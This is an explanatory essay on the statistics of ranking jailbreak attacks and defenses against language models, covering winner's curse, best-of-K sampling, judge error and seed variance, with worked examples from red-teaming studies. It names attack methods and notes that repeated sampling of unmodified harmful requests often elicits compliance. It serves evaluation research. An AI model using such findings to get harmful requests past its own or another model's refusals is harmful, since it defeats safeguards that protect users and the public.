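# Winner's curse and regression to the mean when ranking red teaming methods

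## Why the top score in a comparison is usually too high

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. In artificial intelligence, it mostly means trying to get a language model to do things its developer has trained it to refuse. An attack, often called a jailbreak, is a method for getting the model to comply with harmful requests. A defense is any measure meant to make attacks fail. Red teaming began as a qualitative way to find weaknesses, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers. They then use the numbers to rank attacks, defenses and models.

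Testers usually compare red teaming methods by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests on which a judge counts the attack as a success. An attack that succeeds on 65 of 100 requests has an ASR of 65%. A request is a harmful test item before anyone applies an attack to it. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases in the response, or another language model. The protocol is everything the testers fix before scoring: the requests, the number of attempts allowed, the model's settings, the judge and the scoring rule.

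Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 against 0.40 for a rival. These scores describe what happened in the test. The claim that the new jailbreak is *better* also covers requests nobody tried, much as a drug trial's conclusions cover patients who never enrolled. The estimand is the true quantity that a measured score is meant to estimate. For an attack, it is the success rate over the whole population of requests that the test requests came from, or true ASR for short. Chouldechova and colleagues mainly worry that published ASRs often estimate different things because the protocols behind them differ.

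Even when the protocols match and the judge never errs, a score can be somewhat above or below the true ASR because the test requests are a sample. If someone tests one attack once, the score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But if they test several attacks and report the best one, the top score is too high on average, and it tends to fall if they repeat the test.

### Where the idea comes from

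The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell worked for Atlantic Richfield, which, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, had once won everything it bid on in a lease sale and strained its budget for a couple of years afterwards. In 1971 they published an explanation. When several companies bid for the right to drill the same tract, nobody knows how much oil is there, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overvalued, even if their estimates are right on average over all the tracts they bid for. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that winning bids in the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It is less clear whether the oil companies lost money, since two later studies of the same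 Gulf of Mexico leases reached opposite answers under different assumptions about prices and discount rates. The evidence is clearer from a laboratory experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Thaler distinguishes a strong form of the curse, in which the winner loses money, from a mild form, in which the prize is worth less than the winner had estimated. Only the mild form applies to red teaming, because nobody pays a bid.

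Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones when the measurement is repeated. Francis Galton (1886), in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08. The children deviated from the population average by only two-thirds as much as their parents did. Parents three inches above the average had children about two inches above it, and short parents had children who were less short. Galton thought this happened because children also inherit from remote ancestors, who are average on the whole and dilute the parents' contribution. But his table also showed that the parents of a very tall man were, on average, closer to ordinary height than he was, which dilution through the generations cannot explain. Senn (2011),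 in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, treats the effect as statistical rather than specifically genetic. He simulated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 people, with no treatment in between. The 285 people who counted as hypertensive on the first reading averaged over 2 mmHg lower on the second, though the population average had not changed. They had been selected for high first readings, and many of those readings just happened to be high that day.

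Decision analysts found the same problem when ranking projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a manager who takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the optimizer's curse, and the average shortfall "expected disappointment". With three options of equal true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one estimate). Real differences between the options reduce it. When the true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54 and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. When they are two standard errors apart, it is 0.21 and the best option ranks first 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the article (2007), which fixed a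 simulation error that had produced 0.22 instead of 0.54. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that the manager has not necessarily chosen badly, but is mistaken to believe the estimate for the chosen option.

Strictly, ranking attacks is an example of the optimizer's curse, because the attacks may differ in true ASR, whereas the oil companies were all estimating the value of one tract. Recent papers on language-model evaluation still mostly use the term "winner's curse".

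### Ten equally good attacks

Suppose ten attacks are equally effective, each with a true ASR of 50%, and somebody tests each one on a separate set of 100 requests.

Each request then works like a coin toss, and the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The scores follow a bell curve closely enough that the highest of the ten behaves like the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, rescaled. The expected value of that largest draw is

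10 ∫ x Φ(x)⁹ φ(x) dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. One draw has to land at x and the other nine below it, and any of the ten can be the one on top, which is where the exponent and the factor of 10 come from. The winning attack therefore scores 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7% on average.

The lowest score is, on average, as far below the true rate as the highest is above it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) points out that, by symmetry, the expected distance from the lowest draw to the highest is twice the expected distance from the mean to the highest. Last place therefore averages 42.3%, about 15 points below first, and a paper could easily report that gap as a finding. More extreme results are not rare. A single attack with a true ASR of 50% has a less than 3% chance of scoring 60% or more on 100 requests, but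 the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 25%.

With 50 requests per attack, the standard error rises to 7.1 points, the winner averages 60.9%, and the gap between first and last is about 22 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests, so reducing the winner's average excess to one point would take about 5,900 requests per attack.

The top score is also more inflated when more attacks are compared. When equally effective attacks are each tested on 100 requests, the top score exceeds the true ASR by an average of 4.2 points with three attacks, 7.7 with ten and 10.2 with thirty. Capen, Clapp and Campbell raised the same issue when they asked how a bidder who feels fine about beating two or three others should feel "if he won against 50 others".

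So far each attack has had its own requests, but researchers more often give all the attacks the same ones. Some requests are easy for every attack and others are hard for every attack, so a sample with many easy requests raises all ten scores together without affecting their order. If the errors of any two attacks have a correlation of 0.5, half of the error variance is common to all ten and only the other half affects the order. That half has a standard deviation of 5 × √0.5 = 3.5 points, so the winner's excess falls to 1.54 × 3.5, or about 5.4 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for equally good competitors. The winner's excess is the expected maximum of a set of normal errors, correlated in the way the competitors' results on a single test item are, divided by the square root of the number of items.

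With a correlation of 0.5, any two of the attacks both succeed or both fail on about 75 requests in 100, compared with 50 for unrelated attacks.

| Test of ten attacks, true ASR 50% | Standard error of one score | Winner's average score | Average gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate requests each | 5.0 points | 57.7% | 15 points |
| 50 separate requests each | 7.1 points | 60.9% | 22 points |
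| 100 shared requests, correlation 0.5 | 5.0 points | 55.4% | 11 points |
| 50 shared requests, correlation 0.5 | 7.1 points | 57.7% | 15 points |

At this correlation, testing every method on the same requests improves the ranking as much as doubling the number of requests. It does not make the scores themselves more accurate, because the error common to all methods remains. With 100 shared requests, that error typically moves all the scores up or down together by 3.5 points.

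Luck is unlikely to explain a large gap, though. If the two jailbreaks that scored 0.65 and 0.40 had each been tested on 100 separate requests, the gap between them would be 3.7 times its standard error. Chance hardly ever produces a gap that large when only two methods are compared, so a skeptic would do better to question the protocol.

### How unbiased scores produce a biased winner

Each of the ten scores in the example is unbiased. If somebody ran the comparison a thousand times, each attack's average score would be very near 50%. Picking a score because it is the highest introduces the bias.

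In a smaller case that can be checked by hand, two attacks each have a true ASR of 50%, and luck moves each score up or down by 5 points with equal probability. There are four equally likely outcomes: 45 and 45, 45 and 55, 55 and 45, 55 and 55. Each attack averages 50% over the four, but the higher of the two scores is 45 once and 55 three times, which averages 52.5%.

An ordinary error bar does not correct the upward bias in a top score, because the bar is centered on the inflated score. Xu and colleagues describe the selection effect as one that "no single-model standard error can capture". *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 11 open-weight language models, each tuned by trying several configurations, and compared the winning configuration's reported score with a simulated reference value. It found a consistent upward bias in the winners' scores, and adding a standard confidence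 interval did not change that bias.

The winning score can be too high even when only two methods are compared. Suppose a team modifies an existing attack and makes it 5 points worse. The team compares the two versions in a test whose error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and publishes only if the new version scores higher. That happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 7.6 points, according to a calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), so the published result shows an average improvement of 2.6 points even though the change made the attack 5 points worse.

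### Predicting the repeat score

Real attacks do differ, and the useful question is how much of a lead will survive a second test. Write each score as

score = true value + error

and suppose that the errors have nothing to do with the true values. The variances then add: the variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the total that is real:

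reliability = variance of true values / variance of scores

It runs from 0, where the table is all noise, to 1, where there is no noise at all.

Now somebody repeats the test on fresh requests. Each attack keeps its true value and draws a new error, unrelated to the old one. Whatever the first and second scores have in common must come from the true values, so the covariance between them equals the variance of the true values. The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the first scores, and this ratio is the reliability. Hence

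expected repeat score = average + reliability × (score − average)

If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, this is the exact expected value. Otherwise, it is the best linear approximation to that value.

Suppose an attack scored 60% in a group averaging 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. If all the attacks are equally good, the reliability is 0 and the best guess for the repeat is 50%. If the true ASRs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5 and the best guess is 55%. If they have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 0.9 and the best guess is about 59%. The expected drop therefore depends on how much the true ASRs differ, which a leaderboard doesn't show directly and analysts have to estimate from the data.

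Senn's simulated blood pressures match the formula's prediction. His two sets of readings had a correlation of just under 0.8, which is their reliability. Judging from the spread he gives, the people he selected must have averaged roughly 10 mmHg above the mean on the first reading. The formula predicts that their average would fall by about a fifth of that, or 2 mmHg, on the second reading, and it fell by a little over 2 mmHg.

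The formula also applies to the winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* states that the top scorer's expected true lead over the average is the reliability times its measured lead, and that the average overstatement is (1 − reliability) × the standard deviation of the scores × the expected maximum. For ten attacks at a reliability of 0.5, with errors of 5 points, the winner's expected measured lead is 10.9 points, and its expected true lead is about half of that. The overstatement of 5.4 points is smaller than the 7.7 points for ten equal attacks, because a method now sometimes wins because it is better. At a reliability of 0.9, the overstatement is 2.4 points.

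Developers can also mistake a lower score on re-test for the effect of a patch. Suppose a developer reads that an attack reached 58%, patches the model, runs the attack on new requests and gets 50%. If the attack was the luckiest of ten equally effective attacks, its score would have fallen by the same amount without the patch. Senn makes this point about road junctions that engineers choose for repair after a bad run of accidents, where a before-and-after comparison could make even a useless measure appear to work. The developer can check whether the patch helped by running the new requests on the unpatched model too.

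### Lucky attacks and lucky defenses

Selection inflates the winning attack's score, which makes the attack look more dangerous than it is. As a result, the wrong team gets the credit, other researchers adopt the method as the one to beat, and defenders focus on it when several others would have served as well. But the inflated score also makes the model look more vulnerable than it is, so a developer who acts on it errs on the side of caution.

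Errors at the bottom of an attack ranking are more harmful than errors at the top. Xu and colleagues note that among models of equal ability, scores near the top tend to be inflated and those near the bottom deflated, and the same is true of attacks. In the ten-attack example, the last-place score averages 42%, even though that method is exactly as good as the one in first. A defender who drops it from future testing loses a serious attack because of an unlucky sample of requests.

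With defenses, the winner is the one with the *lowest* ASR, so the error in its score tends to make it look safer than it is. If ten defenses all have a true ASR of 10% against the same attack, and each is tested on 100 separate requests, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, and the lowest score should average 10 − 1.54 × 3 = 5.4%. The normal approximation is less accurate this close to zero, and an exact binomial calculation gives 5.7%. Each defense has a 6% chance of scoring 5% or less, which would make it look at least twice as good as it is, but the chance that the lowest of the ten scores is 5% or less is about 45%.

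This error is smaller in percentage points than the one for attacks, but much larger as a proportion. The winning attack looks about 15% more effective than it is, while the winning defense appears to let through little more than half as many attacks as it really does. A company that installs the defense expects about 57 successful attacks in every 1,000 harmful requests and gets 100. Other researchers can easily check an overstated attack by running it themselves, and then report a lower number. But a company deploys a defense because of its score, and may learn the true rate only from real attacks.

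## Two comparisons of attacks decided by the judge and the number of attempts

In the ten-attack example, every attack got one response per request and the judge made no mistakes, so only luck could distort the order. Published comparisons seldom meet both conditions. In the two cases below, the order of the attacks depended on which judge scored the responses or on how many responses each attack could use, and the gaps were too large to be due to luck.

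### Eight attacks and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight language models: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each attack was tested on the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and three judges scored the results. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second, a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score and counts a score above 0.5 as a success. The third, a larger language model called Qwen3-30B, checks whether the response refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is. A combined score above 0.5 counts as a success.

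The table gives each attack's ASR averaged over the three models, with its rank in brackets.

| Attack | Responses available for judging, per request | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% (1) | 62.7% (1) | 2.7% (8) |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% (2) | 46.0% (2) | 20.7% (6) |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% (3) | 15.3% (4) | 22.7% (5) |
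| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% (4=) | 0.0% (8) | 37.3% (2) |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% (4=) | 21.3% (3) | 26.7% (4) |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% (6) | 6.7% (5=) | 36.7% (3) |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0% (7) | 6.7% (5=) | 52.7% (1) |
| ICA | 1 | 14.0% (8) | 1.3% (7) | 15.3% (7) |

The low-resource-language attacks rank first under keyword matching, with 144 successes in 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), and last under the language-model judge, with 4. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found a likely reason. In 31 of 50, the model had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't answer the request.

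Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders as a whole. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks and n is the number of attacks. For keyword matching and the language-model judge, the squared differences add up to 121.5, so ρ = 1 − 729/504, or about −0.45. (Adjusting for the tie changes this by less than 0.01.) The classifier's order has a correlation of 0.77 with keyword matching and −0.55 with the language-model judge.

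Eight attacks are too few to conclude that keyword matching ranks attacks backwards. Two unrelated rankings of eight would give a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time, and without the low-resource-language attacks the correlation is only −0.18. Still, the keyword ranking would not have helped anyone predict the language-model judge's ranking.

The language-model judge could also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not check its accuracy against independent human labels, and the judge, Qwen3-30B, also helped to run PAP, the attack it ranks first. Neither the classifier nor the language-model judge is consistently stricter. The classifier counts no successes for DeepInception where the language-model judge counts 56, but it counts 94 for the low-resource-language attacks where the language-model judge counts 4. Some of the disagreement may arise because the judges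 scored different responses, since the paper does not fully specify which of an attack's responses each procedure received. Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%. With 50 requests, the standard error of a score is at most 7.1 points, and averaging over three models cannot make it larger, so the gap is at least 13 times the standard error.

### A lead that became a deficit

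Some attacks in the table had one attempt per request and others had several. The three leaders under keyword matching all had at least three. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna, using the language-model judge. In the main comparison, DeepInception got one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses, and scored 64%. They then gave DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so DeepInception, which had trailed by 32 points, led by 50.

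The choice of requests is unlikely to have produced either gap. If we treat the two attacks' results as independent, the original lead is 3.4 times its standard error and the later deficit is 5.9 times. But Nguyen and colleagues ran everything only once, so they could not measure how much a score would vary if they repeated the same attack on the same requests, and they do not claim statistical significance. They also changed two settings for rewriting at once, the number of responses and the number of separate searches. A single search has fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts, and either could have lowered the score. The order of the attacks clearly depended on the protocol, but these results don't show how much of the 82-point swing came from the response limit alone.

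### What each score estimates

These reversals support Chouldechova and colleagues' concern about differing protocols. They argue that the estimand depends on what counts as success, which population the requests represent, what access and resources the attacker has, and how several results for one request become a single verdict.

They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Comparing rewriting with 25 attempts to DeepInception with one violates this condition in the same way. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that each score accurately estimate its estimand, and counting a translated request as harmful help violates it.

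Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat for their attack, Generation Exploitation, against 0.31 for GCG. GCG sampled one response per request, while Generation Exploitation sampled 392, eight under each of 49 model settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge.

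The 0.31 is therefore a one-shot score, an estimate of how often a single response succeeds. The 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 score, which counts a request as a success if at least one of 392 responses succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the ASR fell only modestly when a scoring model picked the response instead of the judge seeing them all. The 58-point gap could reflect a better attack, 391 extra chances or both, and the two published scores are not enough to determine which.

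### How attempts add up

Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding on a given request each time, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Hence

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance of success per response | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 32% |
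| 1% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |

An attack that works once in a hundred tries can therefore get a nearly perfect score if it has 392 of them.

The best-of-K score for a set of requests is the average of this expression over the set, which can't be calculated from the one-shot ASR alone. If attack A always succeeds on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 10% chance per attempt on every request, A leads by 30% to 10% with one attempt. With ten attempts, A still scores 30%, but B scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. The example has no noise, and both rankings are correct for their number of attempts.

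DeepInception's scores on Vicuna also suggest that requests differ in difficulty. If every request had the 32% chance of success implied by the one-shot score, five responses would have given a score of 1 − 0.68⁵ = 85%. The actual score was 66%. Sampling noise may account for part of the shortfall, but extra attempts also help less when some requests almost never succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment. They sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 score rose as the settings made the responses more random. Greater randomness reduced the chance of success on many requests and raised it from almost zero to slightly higher on others, so the average barely changed. But even a slight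 chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts. The original paper had concluded that certain settings make a model more vulnerable, which was mostly untrue for a single response.

### The same number of tries without an attack

An attack that gets 50 attempts should be compared with the unmodified request given 50 attempts, because anybody can send a plain request 50 times. Published baselines often get only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues that tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each. Its baseline was a single response to each unmodified request, which scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat.

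Chouldechova and colleagues reran that baseline with 50 very random responses per request and got an ASR of 0.83. The best attack in the original comparison had a reported ASR of 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the 5-point difference means little, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. Even with one judge, a 5-point difference on 160 requests would be only about 1.3 times its standard error.

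The requests also had problems. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten in the "Political Activities" category and judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly not break it in two. Some of the "successes", with or without an attack, were answers to requests that a model had no reason to refuse.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition without an attack by sending their 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at the default randomness of Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, the score had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 50% under the language-model judge, 80% under the classifier and 100% under keyword matching. Based on an informal human reading of the responses, it was about 42%, less than half the keyword-matching score. A 0.7%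 chance of success per response is enough to produce a best-of-100 score of 50%, so a model that refuses once may still comply if somebody keeps asking.

### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

Let α be the true ASR. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. A measured success is either a real success that the judge recognized or a failure that it mistook for one. Adding the two gives

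expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable models, each with a true ASR of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but makes different mistakes on each. If its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30 on one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the expected measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. The same errors would make one of two equally good attacks appear to lead by 14 points.

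If the judge's error rates are the same for attacks A and B, subtracting one expected score from the other gives

expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × (αA − αB)

A judge with the same error rates for every attack shrinks the gaps between expected scores but keeps their order, provided that it counts real successes as successes more often than it does failures. For one-shot scores, judge error therefore reverses an expected ranking only when the error rates differ between attacks. They seem to differ a lot in Nguyen and colleagues' data. If the language-model judge's verdicts are taken as correct, keyword matching counted about 96% of the low-resource-language attacks' failures as successes. For PAP, the published counts put the figure between 25% and 63%.

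This may be why rankings of *models* often change little when the judge changes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and a language-model judge. The keyword judge gave higher ASRs, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Every model faced the same attacks, so the judges' errors probably affected all the models similarly. All three judges in Nguyen and colleagues' study also ranked Vicuna as the most vulnerable model, followed by Qwen3 and Llama 2.

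Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored higher on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge (40% versus 24%), but lower under a ChatGPT judge (36% versus 64%).

### More attempts, more false successes

Best-of-K scoring gives the judge K chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly passes a fraction f of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of K failures with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. This is the earlier formula with f in place of p, so the same table applies. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures and sees 50 responses per request would give an attack that never worked an ASR of 39.5%. With 392 responses per request, the ASR would be 98%.

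In practice, judge errors are not independent, because they are more common on some requests than on others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had different judges score the same 12 million responses to 400 requests. The share counted as successes was 4.4% under the most lenient labels and 0.12% under the strictest. On the 20 hardest requests, one judge, Granite, marked about 1.4% of the responses as successes, and almost all of these were false. At a constant rate of 1.4%, a best-of-50 test would credit the attack with success on about half of those requests.

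A judge can therefore be accurate enough for a one-shot comparison but too inaccurate for a best-of-50 one. If one attack gets 50 responses and the other gets one, the extra responses produce more false successes as well as more real ones, and the score counts both.

### How often judges err

Keyword matching also performed poorly in an earlier study. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from five people for 1,361 responses to requests modified by 17 attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 higher than people did, on average, and its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, rates how specific and convincing a response is. Rankings from its two versions had correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 with the human ranking. Nguyen and colleagues' language-model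 judge followed the same scoring instructions, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.45 with the keyword ranking, close to the −0.39 for human ratings. This gives some reason to trust their judge over keyword matching, although a different model applied the instructions.

Souly and colleagues also explained why so many apparent successes produced little of use. Attacks that get past a model's refusals tend to make the model less capable.

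*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on 100 responses. Keyword matching counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, and a GPT-4 judge counted 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used program that runs attacks automatically and reports their ASRs. Most of its built-in judges follow fixed rules. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the built-in judges disagreed with a language-model judge on more than 5% of the responses, and in six categories they disagreed on more than half. When another language model served as referee, its verdicts matched those of the built-in judges 72% of the time in those 22 categories and those of the language-model judge 89% of the time, though the built-in judges did better in four categories. Changing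 the judge could raise or lower a reported ASR by up to 33 points. The referee agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, but the paper's first author provided all of those labels.

Replacing keywords with a language model is not always an improvement. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labeled as harmful. Gao reports precision, the share of a judge's counted successes that are real, and recall, which is the same as the TPR. From these one can work out the ASR that each judge would have reported:

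| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR (human labels: 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier is a model trained specifically to judge harmful responses. The other three are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger models might do much better. Still, a paper could have reported 3% or 53% for the same responses depending on its choice of judge, which readers might not notice.

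Better judges exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. On the first set, StrongREJECT matched 89.5% of the labels and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. That set comes from the paper that introduced JADES, which could have favored it, but JADES also ranked first on the second set. Even so, if its errors were independent, a false positive rate of 5.8% would give a completely ineffective attack a score of 26% with five attempts per request.

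### Different attacks fool different judges

A judge's average error rate is a poor guide to its error rate on a particular attack, because attacks fail in different ways. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges passed several kinds of failed response. When a response only reworded the request, keyword matching passed it 88% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 64% and StrongREJECT 17%. When the model had misunderstood the request, StrongREJECT passed the response 39% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 22%. Huang and colleagues deliberately selected misleading failures, so these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary responses. But they suggest that an attack that fails mostly through misunderstanding would do better under StrongREJECT, and one that fails mostly through rewording would do better under the HarmBench classifier.

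Huang and colleagues also wrote a checklist for each request of what a harmful response would have to contain. The best of the ten attacks they tested averaged only about 30%, whereas some earlier papers had claimed ASRs above 90%. The drop doesn't measure judge error alone, because Huang and colleagues had also rewritten most of the requests and scored responses differently. Their score is the average share of checklist items that the responses contain, so a response with half the items counts as half a success. Most earlier papers counted each response as either a success or a failure. Conceptual coherence is as much of a problem here as it was for Generation Exploitation.

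The rankings are easier to compare than the scores. One version of keyword matching ranked the six attacks that need no access to a model's internals in almost the reverse order of the checklist. The judges based on language models gave broadly similar rankings.

### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, the formula for the expected ASR can be solved for the true one:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

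Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from human-labeled responses. Gao suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which removes false successes but does not add back the real successes that the judge missed.

The division also magnifies noise, and the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With the error rates in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the denominator is 0.82 for the GPT-4 judge and 0.336 for keyword matching. After correction, a standard error of 5 points becomes about 6 points for the GPT-4 judge and 15 for keyword matching, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

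Error rates from one set of responses may also be wrong for another. Using those keyword-matching rates to correct the 96.0% for the low-resource-language attacks gives an impossible true ASR of 127%. The two papers may have used different lists of phrases, and Nguyen and colleagues counted the best of four responses. Applying one paper's error rates to the other's results ignores such differences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that judges fail systematically when the responses differ from those they were developed on. A usable correction needs human labels for responses from each attack. For best-of-K scores, Nguyen and colleagues point out that it also needs a check of the whole procedure, including how it selects among the K responses.

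### Why more data would not settle these comparisons

The methods for predicting a repeat score assume that each test brings a new, unrelated error, but a judge's bias recurs in every test. If the low-resource-language attacks were run on 50 new requests, Vicuna would probably translate many of those too, and keyword matching would again give a score near 96%. The reliability formula would treat that repeated mistake as part of the attack's true value. Testing 5,000 requests instead of 50 would cut the largest possible standard error from 7.1 points to 0.7, but the two judges' scores would still differ by about 93 points. Shrinkage, which moves each score toward the group average, would not help either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged when they are equally noisy.

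The 0.89 for Generation Exploitation would probably also hold up on re-test, because the attack would again have 392 responses. Before asking how much of a lead is luck, one has to make sure the scores estimate the same thing. This requires giving the attacks the same number of attempts, or reporting results at several numbers of attempts, and giving the unmodified requests as many attempts as the attacks. It also requires knowing the judge's error rates for each attack.

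This is often impossible to do afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test of GCG would have judged responses to 392 of the 500 candidate prompts it produces for each request. Without a record of each attempt, nobody can convert the published 0.31 into the score that test would have given.

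## Four attacks run repeatedly: how far a score moves by chance

The gaps in those two comparisons were too large to blame on luck, but smaller leads are harder to interpret. Rerunning an attack and changing only the random choices can show how far luck moves its score. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, did this with four attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. They tested 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, using five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and two versions of the judge Llama Guard 3. They took the requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and ran every attack with five seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so changing it changes the random choices.

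A language model judge can also return different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore compared two scoring rules. One counted a success after a single harmful verdict, and the other only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. The ten-verdict rule lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Under both rules, PAIR scored higher than TAP, and TAP scored higher than Best-of-N.

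Different seeds usually gave scores within 20 points of each other. The main exception was Best-of-N with the larger judge, where scores under the ten-verdict rule differed by up to 50 points. Monteuuis and colleagues partly blame the small test, which had only ten requests, so one changed outcome moved a score by 10 points.

### What chance does to ten requests

Chance alone could have produced the spread of 50 points. If an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of ten requests, the highest and lowest scores from five runs will differ by about 36 points on average, and by 50 points or more about a quarter of the time. If the chance is 90% on every request, the average spread is about 20 points. The usual spread of 20 points or less therefore suggests that most requests had the same outcome in nearly every run, while the outcomes for Best-of-N with the larger judge were closer to coin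 tosses.

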